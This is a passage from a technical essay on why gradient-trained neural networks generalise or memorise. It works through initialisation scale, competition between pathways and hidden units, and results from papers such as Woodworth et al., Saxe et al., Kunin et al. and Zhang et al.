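| Starting value of $G$ and $M$ | One layer: $G$ | One layer: $M$ | Separate two-layer paths: $G$ | Separate two-layer paths: $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

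All of these models fit the training examples perfectly. A new example contains the shared feature but neither of the two private ones, so the output on it is $G$. The one-layer model gets two thirds of the way to the target however small its starting weights are, while the two-layer model gets arbitrarily close if its starting weights are small enough.

The starting value matters because it determines how long the paths grow. While the residual is still close to 1, $G$ grows like $e^{2t}$ and $M$ like $e^{t}$. By the time the shared path has grown by the factor of about $1/\epsilon$ needed to fit the target, the private paths have grown by only the square root of that factor, to about $\sqrt\epsilon$. The residual then vanishes and growth stops. Starting a hundred times smaller adds only about 2.3 units of time and cuts the final private contribution to a tenth.

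The calculation also shows when luck in the starting weights can overturn the result. If the private paths start at 0.01 and the shared path at 0.0001, the final values are $G=0.38$ and $M=0.62$, because the private paths' hundredfold head start outweighs the shared path's stronger push. If the private paths start at 0.001 instead, the final values are $G=0.90$ and $M=0.10$, so the shared feature dominates.

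### From a gradual advantage to a threshold

The shared feature in the previous section was a tenth as large as the private ones. In a one-layer model, its share of the output rises gradually with the number of training examples $N$. If each feature has its own two-layer path, the shared path's exponential growth rate is $0.1N$ times that of a private path, so in the time a private path grows by a factor of $G$, the shared path grows by a factor of $G^{0.1N}$. The following shares assume that the weights on each path start with a product of 0.0001 and that every example has its own private feature.

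| Training examples | Shared feature's share of the output, one layer | Shared feature's share, separate two-layer paths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 17% | 97% |
| 100 | 50% | 99.97% |

Below ten examples, each private feature gets a stronger push than the shared one, and feedback between layers makes the network memorise more completely than a single layer would. Above ten, the shared feature takes over almost entirely. Feedback helps generalisation only when the useful features start with the stronger push.

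The private features dominated the one-layer model at 20 examples through their combined effect, but that effect is no longer enough for them to dominate. Each private path has to grow on its own from a small starting value, and the shared path uses up the residual before any of them grows much.

### How small is small enough?

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed diagonal linear networks, which are built entirely of such separate paths. Every input has one path with a positive effect and one with a negative effect. The two cancel at the start, so the initial output is zero however large the weights are. This lets researchers study large starting weights without a large starting output.

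They proved that the initialisation scale decides which of the many perfect fits gradient flow reaches. With very large starting weights, it reaches the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, the squared $\ell_2$ norm. With vanishingly small ones, it reaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, the $\ell_1$ norm. In the worked example the two sums are

$$G^2+2M^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |G|+2|M|$$

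because there are two private features. Under the condition $G+M=1$, the first is smallest at $G=2/3$, $M=1/3$, and the second at $G=1$, $M=0$. Squaring penalises one large coefficient, so the first sum rewards spreading the work over all three features. The second counts only the total, which is 1 if the shared feature does everything and 2 if the private ones do.

The formula also covers the range in between. If each path starts with a weight product of 1, the split is 0.67 to 0.33, as in a one-layer model. With a starting product of 0.1, it is 0.76 to 0.24, and with 0.01, it is 0.91 to 0.09. When the starting weights are large, training is lazy and ends before any path can build on its own growth.

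Woodworth and colleagues found that moderately large initial weights are enough to get very close to the $\ell_2$ solution, but that getting close to the $\ell_1$ solution can require exponentially small ones. The worked example is an easy case because the shared feature has twice its rival's push. If its push were only 10 per cent stronger, starting at 0.0001 would leave the split at 0.69 to 0.31, and reducing the rival to 0.01 would require starting near $10^{-22}$. When features have similar pushes, real training runs are therefore likely to stop somewhere between the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ solutions.

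This difference can determine whether a network generalises at all. Woodworth and colleagues considered a target that depends on only a few of many random inputs. With the $\ell_1$ solution, the number of examples needed to learn the target grows with the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs, whereas with the $\ell_2$ solution it grows with the total itself. Each irrelevant input can help fit the training examples by chance, so it acts as a memorising feature.

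Adding layers strengthens the selection as long as the paths stay separate. With three equal weights in each path, the contribution $c$ grows at a rate proportional to $c^{4/3}q$, so a path that is ahead also has a higher relative growth rate. When the worked example starts at 0.0001, the private contribution ends at 0.0007 instead of 0.01. This agrees with Woodworth and colleagues' finding that depth brings the $\ell_1$ limit closer.

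### When both features travel in the same direction

Most networks do not give each input feature its own path. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives all the inputs and can mix them. Let unit $i$ have incoming weight vector $w_i$ and outgoing weight $b_i$, and keep the network linear with one output. Its equations are

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=b_i\,g,\qquad \frac{db_i}{dt}=w_i\cdot g,\qquad g=\frac1N\sum_k r_k\,x_k$$

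where $x_k$ is now the whole input vector of example $k$. In the worked example,

$$g=r\left(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$$

with the shared feature listed first. As the residual shrinks, $g$ gets shorter but never turns. Layer feedback therefore amplifies the part of each $w_i$ that lies along $(2,1,1)$, while the parts at right angles to it stay as tiny as they were at the start. Every unit that grows ends up carrying the same mixture, with twice as much of the shared feature as of each private one. The sum of all units has the same proportions, so the final split is $G=2/3$ and $M=1/3$. The one-layer model gives exactly this result when it starts at zero.

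Feedback between layers makes the weights grow exponentially from almost nothing here, and the loss curve has the usual plateau and drop, but the mixture grows as a whole. A unit whose incoming vector has length 1 gets a push of $r$ if that vector contains only the shared feature, and $r\sqrt{1.5}$, or about $1.22r$, if it points along $(2,1,1)$. The mixture grows faster than the pure feature because it correlates with more of what the training examples contain.

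*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) proves that when gradient flow fits the data from vanishingly small but non-zero weights, a fully connected two-layer linear network with one output reaches the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) proves the same limit for any depth. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares this result with the diagonal case, where small initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm instead.

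Azulay and colleagues point out that this case is hard to describe in the usual terms. The hidden features change greatly during training, so the regime is not lazy, yet a model with suitable fixed features would have reached the same answer. Large changes in the hidden features therefore don't show that a network has selected some features over others. Feedback can select between features only when different paths carry them.

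A fully connected linear network with several outputs can separate patterns, because modes that link different inputs to different outputs grow independently, as in the calculation by Saxe and colleagues. A linear network with one output has only one such mode. Non-linear units can also separate patterns. A ReLU responds to only some examples, so different units can learn different features even when they feed the same output.

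### Unequal layers

The calculations so far assumed that the incoming and outgoing weights start equal. If they do not, the equations for $a$ and $b$ imply that the difference between their squares, $\delta=b^2-a^2$, stays constant throughout training. The growth of the product is then

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\sqrt{\delta^2+4c^2}\;q$$

When $\delta$ is zero, this is the exponential law from before. When $|\delta|$ is much larger than $c$, the square root is almost constant and the path grows steadily, as in a one-layer model, because the larger weight hardly moves and the smaller one grows at a rate that does not depend on its own size.

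A small product is therefore not enough for strong selection. Suppose every path in the worked example starts with an incoming weight of 0.0001 and an outgoing weight of 1. The product is 0.0001, which gave a split of 0.99 to 0.01 when the two weights were equal. With these unequal weights, the split is only 0.70 to 0.30. Azulay and colleagues proved the corresponding result for diagonal networks. A growing imbalance between layers pushes training towards the lazy regime even as the overall scale shrinks, and which effect dominates depends on how fast the imbalance grows and how fast the scale shrinks.

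Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) showed in *Get rich quick* that the direction of the imbalance also matters. They solved a linear network with a single hidden unit, where training must both turn the incoming weight vector towards the target and adjust its length. They distinguished three cases.

- If the layers are balanced and start small, the vector first turns towards the target while the output stays near zero, and then grows.
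- If the outgoing weight is much larger, an "upstream" initialisation, the incoming weights learn quickly. The network's output follows the same course as ordinary linear regression, so training is lazy.
- If the incoming weights are much larger, a "downstream" initialisation, the outgoing weight quickly fits whatever it can with the initial direction. The vector turns only later, and more slowly the greater the imbalance.

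In linear networks, rapid feature learning therefore needs balanced layers. In ReLU networks, Kunin and colleagues found that an upstream start can speed up feature learning instead. Whether a ReLU responds to an input depends on the direction of its incoming weights, not their length. When these weights are short, a small change can turn them a long way and alter which examples the unit responds to. When a wide ReLU network was trained to imitate a narrow one, units with an upstream start and small overall scale aligned with the narrow network's units and gave the lowest error on new data. Units with a downstream start did not align.

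Similar changes affected larger networks. Faster learning in the first layer made the filters of an image classifier look more like edge detectors, reduced the data needed for an artificial hierarchical task, and shortened the delay before a small transformer generalised on modular arithmetic. These experiments are evidence that relative layer sizes matter in practice, but not that feedback between the layers is responsible, since the upstream case weakens that feedback and instead speeds up the turning of the hidden units.

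In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) solved the learning dynamics of a linear network with any number of hidden units, but only for inputs that all lie along one line. The square of the network's learning speed is the sum of two terms. One grows with the correlation between input and target, while the other depends on the inputs and the initial weights but not on the target. If the second term dominates, the network learns stronger patterns no faster than weaker ones. Xu and Ziyin also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its usual starting weights multiplied by various constants. Every version fitted all the training images, but accuracy on new images fell as the starting weights grew. The theory of separate paths would predict this result, although large weights can also harm a deep network for other reasons.

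### A race between shared and dedicated pathways

In the worked example, a feature gets a stronger push because it appears in more examples. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extends the argument to sections of a network that many tasks can use. It studies gated deep linear networks, in which switches turn parts of a linear network on or off for each example. The switches make the overall function non-linear, but the exact solutions for linear networks still apply between them.

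In the main task, a network has $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs, and for each example it has to carry information from one input group to one output group. All $M^2$ possible routes need the same underlying mapping, but the training data cover only $K$ output groups for each input group. The network could learn a separate pathway for each trained route, which would fit the training data but fail on the other routes. Or it could translate all inputs into one common internal code and use that code to produce the output for any group. The common code also works on untrained routes, as long as each input group and each output group appears in at least one trained route.

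Both solutions reach zero training error, but they learn at different speeds. The gradient for a weight adds up contributions from every route that passes through it. In the shared network, $KM$ trained routes use the middle layer, while each input or output layer serves only $K$. If $P$ routes share a hidden pathway and the training data include all $M^2$ routes, the learning rates have the following factors:

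$$\text{input and output layers: } \frac{\sqrt P}{M^2},\qquad \text{hidden layer: } \frac{P}{M^2}$$

With ten groups on each side, a dedicated pathway's growth has a factor of 0.01 in every layer, while a pathway that all 100 routes share has a factor of 0.1 in the outer layers and 1 in the hidden layer. Layer feedback widens this gap, because each layer's growth is also proportional to the weights in the others. Saxe and colleagues conclude that when both kinds of pathway exist in one network, the most widely shared one fits the target first and leaves little for the rest to learn.

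In the simulations, networks that started from small random weights closely followed the course predicted for full sharing. The advantage of sharing depended on how many routes the training data covered. With few output groups per input group, sharing brought little extra speed and the error on untrained routes was large. From about 40 per cent coverage, networks reliably learned the shared solution. Networks with large starting weights fitted all the trained routes but failed on the others, because each input group kept its own random internal code.

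Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with real images. They rotated the inputs and permuted the outputs in different ways to create 10,000 routes for MNIST and 1,600 for CIFAR-10. As before, performance on untrained routes became nearly as good as on trained ones at about 40 per cent coverage, and only with small starting weights.

If differences in growth rate cause the sharing, a training method that removes these differences should also remove the sharing. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tested this on the routing task. Muon is an optimiser popular for large language models because it trains them faster than older methods. It adjusts each step so that all independent directions in a weight matrix change by about the same amount, however strong the gradient is in each. The paper used a simplified version, Spectral GD, which makes these changes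 exactly equal.

The network had seven input and seven output groups and was trained on only 14 of the 49 routes. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches of examples, it learned the common code and gave correct outputs on routes outside the training set. Spectral GD fitted the 14 trained routes just as well but did poorly on the others. The hidden weight matrix had about four significant directions after ordinary training, as many as the underlying mapping needs, but many more after Spectral GD. Similarly, a two-layer transformer generalised to related but unseen data when trained with ordinary gradient descent but not with Muon.

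This is the most direct evidence for the race, because the network, the data and the final training error were the same and only the relative speeds of learning differed. It also shows how much the result depends on the optimiser, since the architecture allowed sharing in both cases.

In their theory, Saxe and colleagues set the switches by hand, as part of the data, so the network never has to discover which pathway an example should use. They show that a gated network can closely match a ReLU network on a small logical task, but only after choosing switches that imitate what the ReLUs do. In an ordinary ReLU network, each unit's incoming weights determine when it is active, and these weights change during training, so the separate pathways that feedback between layers needs have to form while the race is already under way.

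## How do hidden units in the same layer affect one another?

A ReLU unit responds only to the examples for which its weighted sum is positive. Call this set of examples $A_i$ for unit $i$, and write $r_k$ for the residual on example $k$. Gradient flow changes the unit's incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weight $a_i$ at the rates

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=a_i\,g_i,\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt}=w_i\cdot g_i,\qquad g_i=\frac1N\sum_{k\in A_i} r_k\,x_k$$

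Hidden units in the same layer affect one another only by competing through the residual. When one unit fits part of the target, the residual shrinks on the examples that unit responds to, and every unit that responds to the same examples gets a weaker signal. Units that respond only to other examples get the same signal as before.

### Competition for the same part of the target

Suppose half of the training examples contain feature P, the other half contain feature Q, and every target is 1. Units 1 and 2 respond to P, and unit 3 responds to Q. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be their contributions to the output. With equal incoming and outgoing weights, layer feedback gives

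$$\frac{dc_1}{dt}=c_1(1-c_1-c_2),\qquad \frac{dc_2}{dt}=c_2(1-c_1-c_2),\qquad \frac{dc_3}{dt}=c_3(1-c_3)$$

If the contributions of units 1, 2 and 3 start at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001, they end at 0.91, 0.09 and 1. The contributions of units 2 and 3 start equal and initially grow at the same rate, but unit 3's ends about eleven times as large. This is because unit 1 fits most of the target on the examples with P before unit 2 has grown much, while unit 3 fits its target alone.

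Unit 1's lead over unit 2 stays at ten to one because both get the same push. Competition only stops unit 2 from catching up later.

Competition also affects when a network memorises. Suppose a group of examples shares one feature, and 95 per cent of them have target 1 while the rest are wrongly labelled −1. At first the residual has size 1 on every example. The shared feature fits the group best by outputting 0.9 on every example, which leaves a residual of 0.1 on the correctly labelled examples and −1.9 on the wrongly labelled ones. Learning the shared feature therefore cuts the push on a unit that responds to a single correctly labelled example to a tenth of its original size, but almost doubles the push on a unit that memorises a single wrongly labelled one. This agrees with the late crossover towards wrongly labelled images in Chatterjee's MNIST experiments.

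### How random features become useful ones

Each unit in the example above has a feature from the start, but units in a real network start with random weights and respond to arbitrary mixtures of inputs. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training can turn such units into useful features even when some labels are wrong.

The data form four equally common clusters in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The correct label is $+1$ for the clusters at $\pm\mu_1$ and $-1$ for those at $\pm\mu_2$. This is a version of XOR, a standard problem on which linear classifiers do no better than guessing. An adversary may flip a small constant fraction of the labels.

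The network has $m$ ReLU units, half with an outgoing weight of $+1/\sqrt m$ and half with $-1/\sqrt m$. Training changes only the incoming weights, so the theorem covers a kind of amplification that does not need feedback between the layers.

Consider a unit with a positive outgoing weight whose incoming weights happen to lean slightly towards $\mu_1$. With 10,000 inputs, the cosine of the angle between them is typically only about 0.01. However, the examples in a cluster also vary very little along any one direction, so even this small lean matters. The unit responds to a fraction $\tfrac12+\Delta$ of the cluster at $\mu_1$ and to $\tfrac12-\Delta$ of the cluster at $-\mu_1$, where $\Delta$ does not shrink as $d$ grows. Both clusters have the label $+1$, so each example that activates the unit pulls its weights towards itself. Apart from a constant factor, the net pull towards $\mu_1$ is

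$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\Delta\right)-\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12-\Delta\right)=\tfrac{\Delta}{2}$$

The same unit may also be slightly aligned with $\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$. Those clusters have the label $-1$, so the same calculation has the opposite sign and training reduces this alignment. Examples with flipped labels increase it, but the theorem limits their number so that they cannot cancel the reduction.

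Because the starting weights are tiny compared with the first step, that one step largely determines each unit's new direction. The cosine rises from order $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant that does not depend on $d$. Nearly every unit then responds to all the training examples in one cluster and none in the opposite cluster. A few more steps lengthen the weights and keep them almost at right angles to the clusters of the other class, and the network comes to act like the simple rule

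$$\text{sign}\left(|\mu_1\cdot x|-|\mu_2\cdot x|\right)$$

With high probability, the trained network gives the correct label to every training example, including those whose labels the adversary flipped. On new data with the same share of wrong labels $\eta$, its error is at most

$$\eta+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant, and the result fails with probability at most $4\delta$.

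This proof shows that gradient descent can find generalising features before it memorises, if the network is wide enough to start with many random candidates. The proof depends on tight clusters and on stopping after a fixed number of steps, while every example still substantially affects the weights. In so short a run, competition through the residual has little time to act, and the units separate into four groups mainly because their initial weights leaned in different directions.

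Frei and colleagues also ran much longer simulations, using 400 units and flipping 15 per cent of the labels. The network eventually fitted the flipped labels. Its accuracy on new data then fell when there were far more examples than dimensions. With far more dimensions than examples, accuracy stayed at 85 per cent, the best possible score when 15 per cent of the test labels are wrong. A likely reason is that in high dimensions a network can memorise an example using directions that new examples barely share.

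### A race between similar units

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studied what happens when both layers change and the units have time to compete. The title refers to "lottery tickets", small parts of a randomly initialised network that perform about as well as the whole network when trained alone from the same starting weights. Frankle and Carbin (2019) introduced the idea and found these parts by training a network and removing its smallest weights. They conjectured that training selects these parts by making their weights large, but how it does so remained unclear.

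Pinson's explanation concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. It has three parts.

Units with similar incoming weights tend to turn towards the same direction, an effect called mutual alignment. Such units are active on similar sets of examples. Early in training, when all residuals have about the same size, a unit's target direction is the sum of its active examples from one class minus the sum of those from the other. The unit's outgoing weights determine which class is added, and they turn towards the class that gives the unit more signal. As similar units turn, their sets of active examples become more alike, which brings their target directions closer together.

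Unlocking is the effect of alignment on growth. Let $s_i$ be the length of unit $i$'s incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights, and let $\delta_i$ be the angle between its incoming weights and the target direction $g$. While the loss is still high,

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}\;\propto\;\lVert g\rVert\cos(\delta_i)\,s_i$$

A unit at right angles to its target turns towards it without growing, then grows faster as the angle shrinks. In the time a unit pointing exactly at the target grows a thousandfold, one whose cosine with the target is 0.8 grows about 250-fold, and one with a cosine of 0.5 about 32-fold. Pinson found that turning and growing overlap, and that this gives better-aligned units their lead. Earlier work had treated the two processes as successive phases.

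Racing is competition between units in an aligned group through their shared residual. The first units to reach the target direction grow large and fit that part of the task. This shrinks the residual for the whole group, so later units stay small and removing them afterwards has little effect.

The equations are approximate because they assume that each unit's set of active examples stays fixed and that angles change slowly compared with lengths. Pinson only conjectures that groups of units that share a set of active examples form early in training.

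In experiments, a network of 250 units had to separate greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cats from those of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small starting weights, units more closely aligned with their target direction grew much faster early in training, as predicted. A unit's angle to its target direction after 500 steps, before the loss had dropped, predicted its final size very well, and its angle at the start also helped predict it. Merging units that pointed in almost exactly the same direction cut their number from 250 to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent.

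The effect was weaker with starting weights of a conventional size. Units aligned less, merging them harmed the fit, and the exponential pattern was less clear. The effect was even weaker with 2,000 images. The starting angle still correlated with final size, but the largest units led by a smaller margin. Pinson attributes this to the more varied data, which split the same units among more target directions, so fewer units competed for each one.

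Winners are also hard to predict because the groups move at different speeds. In an XOR-like task whose four clusters lay at different distances from the origin, the network learned the clusters one after another, and the loss fell in four steps. Pruning small units after the first step would have removed units that were about to learn the remaining clusters. In more complex data, target directions also move once the loss begins to fall, so a unit that started badly placed can catch up.

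Competition between units with the same target direction determines which units carry a feature, but not whether the feature generalises. The measurements cover the training loss and the weights, and with only 200 photographs, the target directions may contain much that is specific to those images. Which features are selected depends on $\lVert g\rVert$, which differs between groups and is large when many examples push in the same direction.

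### Dormant and active units

The theory of alternating gradient flows, by Kunin and colleagues, describes competition between groups of units in two-layer networks with very small starting weights. The loss curve of these networks alternates between long flat stretches and sudden drops. In the theory, each unit is at any moment either dormant, meaning too small to affect the output, or active.

Because dormant units contribute almost nothing to the output, they do not affect one another. What matters for each is its utility, the average product of its output and the residual left by the active units:

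$$U_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_i(x_k)\,r_k$$

where $f_i$ is the unit's output when its weights, scaled to a total length of 1, keep their direction. All units start out dormant, and the algorithm then repeats two steps.

1. Each dormant unit turns in the direction that increases its utility. The algorithm adds up each unit's utility over time, and the first unit whose total reaches a threshold becomes active.
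2. The active units change together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. The remaining residual then determines new utilities for the dormant units.

The threshold reflects how far a unit has to grow. In an ordinary two-layer network, the logarithm of a dormant unit's size increases at the rate $2U_i$. A unit that starts at size 0.001 has to grow a thousandfold, so this logarithm must increase by 6.9. Doubling the unit's utility halves the time this takes, while starting ten times larger shortens it by only a third. A good direction can therefore make up for a considerably smaller starting size.

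An active unit can also become dormant again. In a diagonal linear network, where every input has its own path, this happens when an older path's contribution falls back to zero as the network fits the newly active paths. The network can lose a feature it learned early if later features make it unnecessary.

For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the same sequence of steps as the algorithm as the starting weights approach zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture the sequence and support it with simulations. There is no general proof for two-layer networks, so in non-linear networks the algorithm is an approximation whose predictions need testing.

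One test used modular addition, in which the network has to find the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. Kunin and colleagues represent the number $a$ by rotating a fixed list $x$ of $p$ values by $a$ places, as if the values were arranged in a circle. The network receives the lists for $a$ and $b$ and has to produce the list rotated by $a+b$ places. Its units square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU.

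Any such list is a sum of waves that go round the circle a whole number of times. Let $|\hat x[k]|$ be the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant unit maximises its utility when its weights form waves at the strongest frequency, and that this maximum is proportional to $|\hat x[k]|^3$. A frequency with half the strength therefore offers only an eighth of the utility. Once a group of units has fitted the strongest frequency, that frequency disappears from the utility of the remaining units, but the terms for the other frequencies do not change. The next group then learns the second strongest frequency. If $\xi_1,\xi_2,\dots$ are the frequencies in order of strength, the loss after the network has learned $q$ of them is

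$$\ell^{(q)}=\frac1p\sum_{i>q}|\hat x[\xi_i]|^2$$

In a simulation with $p=20$ and 18 hidden units, the list contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its training closely matched a numerical run of the algorithm.

This is an unusually clear case of competition through the residual, because fitting one feature removes exactly that feature from the signal. The derivation simplifies by assuming that a whole group of units becomes active together. Fitting a frequency completely takes more than one unit, and six are enough. The prediction also requires waves of different strengths. Most studies of this task use a list with a single 1 and otherwise zeros, which makes all frequencies equally strong, so no frequency has an advantage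 in the data.

The experiment trained the network on all $p^2$ pairs of numbers, leaving none to test generalisation. It can explain the order in which features appear, but not why a network trained on only some of the pairs would learn a feature that works for the rest.

### Why networks add units a few at a time

The flat stretches occur near saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that a wide network has saddles that come from narrower networks. For example, if a network with one hidden unit has reduced its loss as far as one unit can, adding a second ReLU unit with all weights zero leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero, although two units could fit the data better.

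Zhang and colleagues also prove that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one during training. Two units with identical weights get identical gradients, so they remain identical. A ReLU unit with zero weights stays at zero. Two ReLU units whose weights are proportional by a positive factor stay proportional. In each case, the network could produce the same output with one fewer unit. A network's number of effective units is the number it needs to produce its output.

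Together these results describe how a network can move from one saddle to another. Training is slow near a saddle with one effective unit. If only one more effective unit grows as the network leaves that saddle, it reaches a solution with two, and so on. Zhang and colleagues define a simple solution as one that needs few effective units. For a ReLU network, this means the output has few kinks, or places where its slope changes.

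Networks follow such routes only if one new unit or direction grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes of this faster growth. In a linear network, all units turn towards the strongest pattern in the data, so they act as a single unit. If the second pattern is half as strong and the starting weights are about 0.0001, the part of the weights along the second pattern is only about 0.01 when the part along the first reaches 1.

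The other cause arises in networks whose hidden units depend on the square of their incoming weights. Their growth resembles the equation

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^2,\qquad v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}$$

Here larger units grow faster even relative to their size. Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one is only at 0.083, so the larger unit's lead has grown from 11 per cent to a factor of twelve. With exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would still be 11 per cent.

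The two causes lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. The quadratic case was linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models, with attention heads in place of hidden units.

| | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| What gets ahead | A direction that all units share | One head |
| Where the lead comes from | Differences in strength between patterns in the data | Differences between starting weights |
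| Effect of adding units or heads | Almost none | Shorter flat stretches |
| Effect of making all patterns equally strong | Only the initial flat stretch remains | Flat stretches get shorter but remain |

The proofs about saddles and about units that stay identical cover many architectures, including deep ones. The analysis of growth covers only two-layer linear and quadratic networks close to the start of training, and Zhang and colleagues describe their argument for the later route as heuristic. For ReLU networks, they rely on simulations and earlier work on special cases. They expect networks with the smooth function tanh to be an exception. These initially behave like linear networks, but units with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so the networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. Large random starting weights are another expected exception, because they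 place a network too far from any narrow solution.

A network can learn in stages even if its weights don't start near zero. A linear network with large starting weights did so when those weights already had the structure of a narrow network. Its loss fell quickly at first and reached flat stretches only later.

A preference for few units helps generalisation if learning the general rule takes fewer units than memorising. This is plausible for the XOR-like data, where four units can represent the rule but fitting the flipped labels takes more. It is not true of every task, since Henighan and colleagues' network memorised and generalised with the same two hidden units, so the number of effective units did not distinguish the two solutions.

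### Stopping before every example fits

If training leaves a network with only a few effective units, the network may lack the flexibility to memorise even though it has many weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* that a network can remain in this state until the end of training.

Boursier and Flammarion's explanation begins with early alignment. When a unit's starting weights are tiny, they change direction long before they grow in size. Boursier and Flammarion show that, with many training examples, the directions units can settle on are close to those an infinite dataset would allow. For simple targets, there are only one or two such directions. With few examples, there may be many more. If all $n$ examples are at right angles to one another, the number of directions grows like $2^n$.

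The main theorem concerns a target of the form $y=\beta\cdot x+\text{noise}$. After early alignment, every unit with a positive outgoing weight responds to the same half of the examples, those with $\beta\cdot x\ge 0$. Every unit with a negative outgoing weight responds to the other half. All the positive units therefore get the same signal, and they stop changing when

$$\sum_{k:\,\beta\cdot x_k\ge 0} r_k\,x_k=0$$

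This is also the condition for an ordinary least-squares fit to that half of the data. Individual residuals can still be large, because only their weighted sum has to be zero. To fit the noise on one example, the network would need units that respond to different parts of that half, and early alignment has removed such differences. The network therefore learns one least-squares fit for each half, and together the two fits approximate the true linear relationship. Adding hidden units does not change this result.

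Boursier and Flammarion define the optimisation threshold as the number of examples beyond which the network no longer fits all the training data. Their proof requires on the order of $d^3\log d$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 numbers, so $d^3$ is nearly 30 billion, while the training set has 50,000 images. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the finding that image classifiers can fit random labels.

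Its other conditions are also restrictive. The distribution of inputs has to be symmetric, no input may lie near the boundary between the two halves, and the outgoing weights have to start out larger than the incoming ones. In Frei and colleagues' longer simulations, by contrast, a small ReLU network did go on to fit flipped labels, even with many more examples than dimensions. Early alignment can permanently prevent memorising, but not on all data.

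### Units that divide up a class

In the theories above, units specialise because each responds to a different part of the data. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) looked for this specialisation in networks that had generalised well and in others that had memorised.

The dataset used 30 hidden patterns, divided between two classes. Each pattern switched on five of the 500 inputs, and the training labels identified only the class of each example. The network had one layer of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained until it classified every training example correctly. Changing the noise in the training data varied how much the network memorised. Moderate noise, with a standard deviation of 0.4, produced a network that did well on new examples at many noise levels. At a standard deviation of 1.2,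 the noise obscured the patterns and the network memorised the training examples instead.

In the network that generalised, the most influential units distinguished between patterns within a class as well as between the two classes. If a unit responded more strongly to some patterns of a class than to others, training tended to strengthen its stronger responses and weaken its weaker ones. Peiffer and colleagues call this "winner-take-most". Some units ended up distinguishing patterns within a class more sharply than the classes themselves. Different units favoured different patterns, depending on their random starting weights.

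The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the ReLU, used only one hidden unit, or reduced the noise in the training data. Accuracy was then about 80 per cent, and the units separated only the two classes. It makes sense that a single unit does not show the effect, because when one unit's response to a pattern falls, other units have to classify that pattern.

From about the sixth pass through the data, the losing patterns moved against the direction their own gradients favoured. Peiffer and colleagues attribute this to difficult examples, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. As the network learns the easier examples, the difficult ones make up a growing share of the loss and come to dominate the gradient. Only patterns that strongly activate a unit have enough examples pushing in the same direction to withstand this. Competition through the residual therefore also changes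 which examples control each unit's weights.

Peiffer and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, and their evidence does not establish that winner-take-most behaviour causes generalisation. They compare the two networks using only the most influential unit in each. The networks also trained on datasets with different amounts of noise, so the patterns were harder to find in one than in the other. Removing the ReLU or all but one unit changes what a network can represent, which could lower accuracy whether or not units specialise.

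### What is being selected?

Many people who discuss neural networks online describe the growth of whole circuits in similar terms. A circuit that works slightly better than a rival reduces the loss more, so training strengthens it more and leaves little loss for the rival to reduce. Some compare this process to crystals forming in a solution, where small clusters appear and dissolve until some are large enough to last, and the largest then collect most of the material.

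In this analogy, the residual corresponds to the dissolved material, since growth in one place uses up what growth elsewhere would need. However, crystals need random motion to start forming, whereas the theories above mostly leave out random noise during training and have randomness only in the starting weights. The calculations apply to hidden units or paths in small networks, and nobody has derived the same equations for circuits that span many layers.

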